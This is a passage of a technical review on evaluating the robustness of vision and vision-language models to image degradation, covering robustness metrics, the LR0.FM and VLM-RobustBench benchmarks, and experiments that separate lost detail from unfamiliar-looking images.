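Loss of accuracy can be measured as the share of a model's advantage over chance that remains after degradation. This measure can be applied to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a random AI-generated image above a random real one, where guessing gives 0.5. In a test of vision-language models, the average AUC fell from about 0.84 on clean images to 0.68 with the strongest processing. The models kept 81% of their original AUC but only about half their advantage over chance.

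For ALBEF, the retained margin is zero on the aircraft and −24% on EuroSAT, which correctly shows that nothing useful remained. But the formula is unstable when clean accuracy is close to chance, because it then divides by a very small number. In that case, the tester should report the two accuracies instead of the ratio.

### Averaging over datasets

An average over many datasets can also hide differences between them. The 66 models in LR0.FM rank in much the same order on most of its 15 datasets. When they are ranked by a simple average of relative robustness at 16 pixels, the rank correlation is 0.99 with the ImageNet ranking but only 0.26 with the ranking on EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset. The average is therefore a poor guide to which models are most robust on satellite images.

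Pathak and colleagues therefore weight the datasets:

weighted robustness = Σ ( weight × corrected robustness ) / Σ weights

An optimiser searched for weights to bring the overall ranking closer to the rankings on four chosen datasets, including EuroSAT and ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs. The new weights raised the correlation with EuroSAT from 0.26 to 0.49 and with ImageNet-A from 0.56 to 0.68.

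The drawbacks of the weighting were a slightly lower average correlation across all 15 datasets (0.87 instead of 0.89) and a score that is harder to interpret. EuroSAT and ImageNet-A supply 44% of the total weight, while four other datasets together supply less than 1%. Under milder degradation, at 64 and 128 pixels, the weighted ranking matches individual datasets no better than the simple average does.

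The choice of average can change which model ranks higher. At 16 pixels, the larger CLIP model ViT-L/14 scores 25.7 to ViT-B/16's 21.0 on the simple average, but 18.2 to 19.9 on the weighted one. Pathak and colleagues report both and acknowledge that the weighted score may not reflect true robustness. For a particular use, the result on the dataset most similar to it is more informative than either average.

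### What a usable report contains

A single average also doesn't show how a model's accuracy changes with degradation strength. Suppose one model's accuracy at five increasing strengths is 80, 78, 75, 30 and 12%, and another's is 65, 60, 55, 50 and 45%. Both average 55%, but the first model is much more accurate under mild degradation and much less accurate under severe degradation. A report should therefore give the accuracy at every strength, preferably with strength expressed in a unit such as pixels across the target. This also shows whether accuracy ever rises as degradation gets stronger, as *VLM-RobustBench* found for some vision-language models.

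The report should name the resampling kernel, the library and its version, and list every operation in order, because these details can change the measured accuracy. In the main test in LR0.FM, Pathak and colleagues enlarged the 16-pixel image and then cropped it. For a comparison with super-resolution software, they cropped the small image first and also converted its pixel values. The same model, EVA-B/16, had an average accuracy of 28.1% with the main procedure and 25.0% with the other, a difference at least as large as several published improvements in robustness.

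Becker and colleagues recommend that a report also state how the tester assigned images to degradations. Applying all 59 transformations at five levels to 5,000 images produces 1,475,000 test images. Giving each image one transformation at one level takes far less computation but leaves only about 17 images per combination, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points.

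Every accuracy should be reported with the chance level. When the classes are equally common, the chance level is 1 divided by the number of classes. If 90% of the images show an empty road, a model that always answers "empty" scores 90%, so the baseline is 90%.

Uncertainty depends on the number of images and on whether the clean and degraded tests use the same ones. Using the same images reduces it. If accuracy on 1,000 images falls from 80% to 60%, and the model was already right on the clean version of every image it gets right when degraded, relative robustness is 75% with a margin of error of about 3 points. With separate sets of 1,000 images, the margin would be about 4.5 points.

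Images of the same scene are not independent, so Gushchin and colleagues group related images when they calculate their 95% intervals. A tester with drone video should do the same, since 300 frames of the same five people provide little more evidence than a few good frames about how the detector will perform on other people.

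## Whether models fail from lost detail or from unfamiliar images

A model can score lower on degraded images for two reasons, and the score alone doesn't distinguish them. If the image no longer contains the detail needed to answer, no model can recover it, and the remedy is a better camera. If the detail is still there but the image looks so unlike the training data that the model misreads it, training on degraded images, or simply preparing them differently, may restore much of the accuracy at far lower cost.

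Often both causes contribute, and in principle a tester can split the loss between them:

accuracy drop = (clean accuracy − best possible accuracy) + (best possible accuracy − actual accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is what an ideal model would achieve on the degraded images. The first bracket is the loss from missing detail, and the second is the loss that a better-prepared model would avoid. Nobody can test an ideal model, but its accuracy must be at least as high as that of any person or model tested on the same images. Suppose a classifier falls from 80% to 50% on pixelated photographs, and people get 70% of the same photographs right. The best possible accuracy is then at least 70%, so missing detail explains at most 10 of the 30 lost points.

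Researchers can set this minimum by testing people, the same model after training on degraded images, or the same model on the same pixels enlarged with a different kernel. Success in any of these tests proves that the detail is still there, but failure in all of them doesn't prove that it is gone, because a better model might succeed.

### What downscaling removes

When software averages a block of 4 by 4 pixels, it replaces 16 values with one and loses 15 independent patterns of variation within the block. Together, such patterns form the null space of the averaging, which is everything in the original that the small image cannot show.

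*Super-Resolution as Spatial Downscaling* (Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah, 2026) tested networks that enlarge satellite images and split each network's squared error into the part that the small image could have corrected and the part in the null space. The null space held at least 99.7% of the error. The share would probably be lower for a real camera, because the small images in this experiment had no sensor noise and came from a known operation.

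Downscaling permanently removes fine detail, so any detail a network seems to restore is a guess. But many questions don't depend on fine detail. For example, a model can tell a forest from a car park even when the image doesn't show individual leaves.

### LR0.FM

The LR0.FM benchmark of Pathak and colleagues tests zero-shot classification, in which a model matches images to written class names without training on examples from the dataset. It covers 66 vision-language models from 10 families. The team shrank the images with a bicubic filter, to as little as 16 pixels wide, then enlarged them again. Most of the decline in accuracy came below 64 pixels.

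Larger models generally kept more of their accuracy. Missing detail cannot explain this difference, because all the models received the same pixels. The quality of the training data also mattered more than its quantity.

Models fine-tuned for a particular task and models with a higher input resolution were less robust. An image 16 pixels wide has to be enlarged 14 times for a model that accepts images 224 pixels wide, and 21 times for one that accepts 336 pixels. Both enlarged versions contain the same information, but the larger one is smoother and so probably less like a normal photograph.

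Low resolution disturbed the models' early layers more than their later ones, and many of the wrong answers were still semantically reasonable. The early layers may be affected more because they receive nearly uniform patches instead of the edges and textures they learned from. A common design cuts a 224-pixel-wide image into patches 16 pixels wide, so if the image was enlarged from an original only 16 pixels wide, each patch covers little more than one original pixel.

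These findings are correlations among ready-made models, which differ in several ways at once. Pathak and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They kept a model's original weights fixed and added trainable tokens, extra vectors that adjust its features for low-resolution images. This improved accuracy on several datasets even though the images contained no more detail, so unfamiliarity must have caused part of the drop in accuracy.

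### What people can recognise

Torralba (2009), in *How Many Pixels Make an Image?*, found that observers could identify the type of scene in colour images of only 32 by 32 pixels. They could also report four or five of the objects in a scene with 80% accuracy, even though some of these objects were unrecognisable on their own. The surroundings evidently helped, so cropping objects out of their scenes before degrading them removes information that both people and models could use.

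Models in LR0.FM had already lost accuracy at 32 pixels, but the two results aren't directly comparable because naming a kitchen or a street is easier than telling apart the aircraft types in LR0.FM. A fair comparison would use the same images and questions.

Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, compared people with three well-known networks of the time on 12 kinds of image degradation. People were more robust on nearly all of them. Yet networks trained on one kind of distortion consistently beat people on it, so the distorted images still contained useful detail that the original networks had failed to use. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, however, did not make a network robust to uniform noise. The networks are now old, but the result agrees with the later finding of Mintun and colleagues that training helps most with corruptions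 similar to those in the training images.

A poor human score doesn't prove that the information is missing. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people which of two image generators had made a picture. The participants were right 62.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A ResNet-50 network averaged 99.99% on the same pairs of generators. The images were undegraded, so people had overlooked cues that were present. A short hint about what to look for raised their score to 71.6%.

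### The same pixels, enlarged differently

The kernel that enlarges a small image adds no information about the scene, so if accuracy depends heavily on the kernel, the model is reacting to the look of the image. Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah tested this with 2,100 aerial photographs from UC Merced, a land-use classification dataset. They shrank the photographs to a half or a quarter of their width, then enlarged them either by copying pixels into blocks (pixelation) or smoothly, with a bicubic filter.

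A ResNet-50 network with fixed weights turned each image into features, and a simple classifier learned to identify land use from those features. The team trained the classifier either on sharp images only or on the same version of the images used for testing. The study doesn't name the network used for the low-resolution scores in the third column, but it was presumably the same one.

| Test images | Share of the pixels kept | Classifier trained on sharp images | Classifier trained on the same version |
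|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 100% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Half width, pixelated | 25% | 40.4% | 90.2% |
| Half width, smooth | 25% | 91.4% | 95.0% |
| Quarter width, pixelated | 6% | 11.5% | 84.5% |
| Quarter width, smooth | 6% | 81.1% | 94.5% |

At a quarter of the original width, pixelation lowered accuracy by 84.5 points when the classifier was trained only on sharp images. Smoothly enlarging the same pixels recovered 69.6 of those points, and training the classifier on the smooth images recovered another 13.4, leaving a gap of 1.5 points. When the team trained the whole network instead of only the final classifier, accuracy was between 97.5% and 98.6% on every version of the images, including the pixelated ones.

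Almost none of the original loss therefore came from missing detail. A tester who ran only the harshest combination would have reported 11.5% and might have rejected an adequate camera. The reduction matches that of ImageNet-C's strongest pixelation level, so scores at that level may also partly measure the effect of block edges on models.

The size of this effect depends on the network. When the classifier was trained and tested on the same version of the images, pixelation to a quarter of the width lowered accuracy by 3.9 points with features from MobileNetV2, a smaller network, and by 11.5 points with features from ResNet-50.

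Super-resolution networks improved land-use accuracy little compared with smooth (bicubic) enlargement. The change ranged from −1.0 to +3.1 points across both feature networks, both ways of training and both scales, and only 7 of the 24 differences were statistically significant. Both methods enlarge a small image, so the small differences between them don't mean that resolution made no difference. Simple sharpening was no better than bicubic enlargement, so the networks' small gains are unlikely to have come merely from crisper edges.

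### VLM-RobustBench

A much wider test, *VLM-RobustBench* (March 2026), covers 11 open-weight vision-language models from four families. It applies 42 transformations at three levels and another seven that are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. Its main results come from nine of the models, which answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. The MMBench questions depend mostly on the image, while the MMMU-Pro questions depend more on subject knowledge and reasoning. On MMBench, the nine models averaged 88% with the clean image and 41% with no image, so seeing the image added about 47 points.

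The largest losses on MMBench, between 26 and 34 points, came from an operation called "upsample". The paper attributes these losses to resampling artefacts. But its text describes the operation only as interpolation with scale factors of 1.5, 3 and 6, without specifying whether the software then keeps the whole enlarged image, shrinks it again or crops it to the original size.

The meaning of the result depends on whether the enlarged images were cropped. Enlarging a whole image removes no detail, so a loss of 34 points would be striking evidence that models fail on unfamiliar images. Cropping after a sixfold enlargement would leave only a thirty-sixth of the scene, and no model could answer questions about the rest. The pattern of losses would fit cropping, since the Qwen3-VL models lost 2, 13 and 29 points at the three levels, where a crop would keep 44%, 11% and 3% of the scene. Until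 it is clear whether the images were cropped, these losses are not evidence for either explanation.

Elastic stretching came next, with losses of 23 to 29 points at its strongest level. It moves parts of the image out of place, which can destroy small shapes and text as well as make the image look strange.

The results for pixelation and downsampling are easier to interpret. The table shows the average loss in each family on MMBench at the strongest level, in percentage points.

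| Model family | Pixelation, 20% of the width | Downsampling, 15% of the width |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Molmo2 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 11.4 | 8.8 |
| InternVL3.5 | 13.0 | 9.7 |

Pixelation keeps 4% of the pixels and downsampling only about 2%, yet pixelation did more harm in all four families. If missing detail were the main cause, downsampling should have done more harm. The hard edges of the blocks are a likely reason, as in the land-use experiment. But the paper doesn't name the kernels, and a crude one in the pixelation step could have added aliasing.

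The differences between model families also suggest that lost detail doesn't explain all of the failures. InternVL3.5 lost more than twice as much as Qwen3-VL on identical pixelated images, so about half of its loss was avoidable. At the middle level, which keeps a quarter of the pixels, Qwen3-VL lost 0.4 points and InternVL3.5 lost 1.6. With 869 questions, differences that small may be due to chance.

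### Reversible changes and mild glass blur

The clearest evidence in *VLM-RobustBench* comes from turning images upside down and inverting their colours, which are both reversible and so remove no detail. On MMBench, turning images upside down lowered the nine models' scores by 10.3 points on average, and inverting the colours lowered them by 10.1. Pixelating images to 4% of their pixels, which does remove detail, lowered them by about 9.4.

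Some of that loss is not model error, because these changes can alter the right answer. A red bus looks cyan after inversion, but the answer key still lists "red". Inversion had a much weaker effect on MMMU-Pro, where it lowered scores by 1.4 points. Removing questions about colour, direction and written text before testing would give a cleaner measurement.

Glass blur gave a stranger result. It usually moves pixels short distances at random and smooths the image. At the mildest level it cost 8.1 points on MMBench on average, more than many transformations at their strongest. Its effect then weakened as the blur grew:

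| Model family | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |

A steady loss of detail would produce the opposite trend. The only setting listed for glass blur is the strength of the smoothing. If the pixels move equally far at every level, stronger smoothing may hide the ragged edges they leave, which could explain the trend. Mintun and colleagues likewise found that glass blur acted more like noise than blur. This would support unfamiliarity as the cause, but not conclusively, because the usual algorithm also smooths the image before moving the pixels, and moving pixels does less damage in a smooth image.

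*VLM-RobustBench* suggests more broadly that moving or resampling pixels may create patterns within image patches that the model never learned. Changes in brightness or compression should do less harm because they leave the local arrangement of pixels intact. Consistent with this, the Qwen3-VL models lost only 0.3 points under strong JPEG compression.

The benchmark does not test this hypothesis, and some of its results fit it poorly. Colour inversion and strong shot noise both leave every pixel in place, yet inversion lowers scores by 10 points and shot noise lowered Gemma 3's score by 12.9. A direct test could pixelate images with blocks that either line up with the model's patches or straddle them. If patches are the problem, accuracy should differ between the two versions, even though both keep the same amount of detail.

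Bigger models and longer reasoning helped little. Within a family, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an average MMBench loss only 0.4 to 1.4 points smaller, and each of these estimates is based on two or three models. The two Qwen3-VL models that reason at length lost 1.8 and 3.0 points on average over all settings, compared with about 1.9 and 2.5 for their direct-answer counterparts.

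A later version of *VLM-RobustBench*, for the ICML 2026 conference, covers 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. It reports the same general pattern, with losses of about 8 points from mild glass blur and up to 34 points from resampling and geometric changes. None of the named models is among the strongest available now, and the strongest may lose different amounts.

### Training on degraded images

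If a model regains its accuracy after training on degraded images, those images still contained the detail it needed. Cui and colleagues ran this test in 2022 with an object detector called CenterNet. They shrank images by a random factor of up to 4, blurred most of them and added noise. They then tested the detector on cars in KITTI, a set of street photographs, and on the 80 kinds of object in COCO.

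| Training and test images | KITTI cars | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on clean images | 85.6 | 30.0 |
| Trained on clean, tested on degraded | 42.2 | 14.5 |
| Trained and tested on degraded | 76.0 | 16.4 |
| RestoreDet, tested on degraded | 80.5 | 18.2 |

The scores are average precision. RestoreDet, the team's own method, trains the detector on clean and degraded images and also teaches it to identify the degradation and rebuild the sharp image. Ordinary training on degraded images recovered 78% of the lost score on KITTI but only 12% on COCO.

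Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. On KITTI, a predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half. COCO's score also includes much stricter overlap thresholds, which are hard to meet when an object's outline is blurred. COCO also contains many small objects, and the detector's score on these fell from 10.6 on clean images to 1.2 on degraded ones. Training on degraded images raised it only to 1.5. For large objects, the same training recovered about a third of the lost score.

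Another result from the same study suggests that the small objects still had usable detail that retraining had failed to bring out. On COCO images shrunk by a factor of 4, the detector trained on clean images scored 7.3, and training on degraded images raised this to 10.5. Enlarging the small images twofold with a bicubic filter, without any new training, gave 12.9. CenterNet predicts objects on a grid coarser than its input, so a larger input gives it more places to put them.

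Enlarging images too much can also lower the score. Restoring them to full size gave only 9.6, because the score for large objects fell from 34.4 to 17.6, while the score for small objects rose slightly. A tester should try more than one size before attributing a low score to the camera.

Retraining can also mislead in the other direction, because a model may improve just from more training. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) included a control for this in *Beyond Feature Fidelity*. They connected an image encoder, DINOv3, to four language models, each through a small trainable network called a readout. They then degraded the images with noise, blur, compression and exposure changes, and compared further training of the readout with a recovery module, which is meant to turn the features of a degraded image back into those of the clean one.

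Recovery alone raised the score in only 6 of 36 combinations of language model and benchmark. Training the readout on the recovered features beat recovery alone in 33 of the 36, but it beat training the readout on the unrepaired features in only 10. These counts don't take statistical significance into account.

The control used GQA, a set of questions about photographs, and the language model LLaVA-1.5:

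| Training of the readout | Repaired features | GQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 58.99 |
| Original | Yes | 58.82 |
| More training, clean images only | Yes | 59.35 |
| More training, clean and degraded images | Yes | 59.67 |
| More training, clean and degraded images | No | 59.74 |

With repaired features, the additional training raised the score by 0.85 points, but control training without any degraded images raised it by 0.53. Without the control, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the model adapting to degradation. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not fully separate lost information from a mismatch between features and readout. They also didn't test low resolution, so the small gains provide little evidence of how much training could help with that.

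A tester can measure the effect of familiarity by training two versions of a model for the same number of steps, one on clean images only and one with degraded images added, and comparing their scores on degraded images. If the degraded images are simulated, the result may not hold for real ones. In the face-recognition experiment by Luevano and colleagues, the training that worked best on downscaled faces was not the best on faces captured at low resolution.

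### How the task changes the loss

Some tasks need almost no resolution. Peng and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to name which of four image generators had made a picture, so guessing would give 25%. They repeated the training and the test at several resolutions:

| Resolution | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full | 100.0% |
| 32 by 32 pixels | 100.0% |
| 8 by 8 pixels | 99.2% |
| 2 by 2 pixels | 84.7% |

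An image of 2 by 2 pixels has only 12 colour values, but these were enough to tell the generators apart, apparently because the generators tend to produce different colours and brightness levels. In a separate test on full-size images, colour statistics alone gave 93% accuracy, and brightness and contrast statistics alone gave 91%. A four-pixel image can be nearly perfect for identifying its generator, even though no object would be recognisable in it.

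Recognizing land use also depends mainly on broad patterns, which helps explain why a retrained network lost so little. Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah found a larger lasting loss when the task was to detect whether buildings had changed between two dates. They measured performance with F1, which accounts for missed changes and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect result. With ResNet-50 features and a classifier trained on each version of the images, F1 was 0.793 for sharp images. For images reduced to a quarter of the width, it was 0.730 with smooth enlargement and 0.650 with pixelation. The best super-resolution network reached 0.753.

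The gap of 0.063 between sharp and smooth images was statistically significant. Missing detail is a reasonable explanation, since the outline of a house matters more here than the general look of the area, but it isn't the only one. With MobileNetV2 features, the gap was 0.028 and could have been due to chance. Training a whole network removed the remaining loss for land use. The team didn't try this for buildings, where it might also have narrowed the gap.

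Block edges caused errors in this task as well. The team compared pairs of images that showed the same unchanged place and differed only in JPEG quality. When the images were reduced to a quarter of their width, the detector reported a change in 32.5% of the pixelated pairs and 3.2% of the smoothly enlarged pairs.

The Croatian search-and-rescue detector missed most people in its coarsest photographs. A person 1.7 metres tall who is lying down still spans about 27 pixels at that scale, so much of the loss may be avoidable. The team could enlarge the coarse photographs before detection, then retrain the detector on downscaled versions of the sharp ones, and test both remedies on real photographs taken from the same height as the coarse ones. If either remedy restored recall, the drones could fly higher and search more ground per flight. If neither did, it would be safer to fly lower or fit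 a longer lens.
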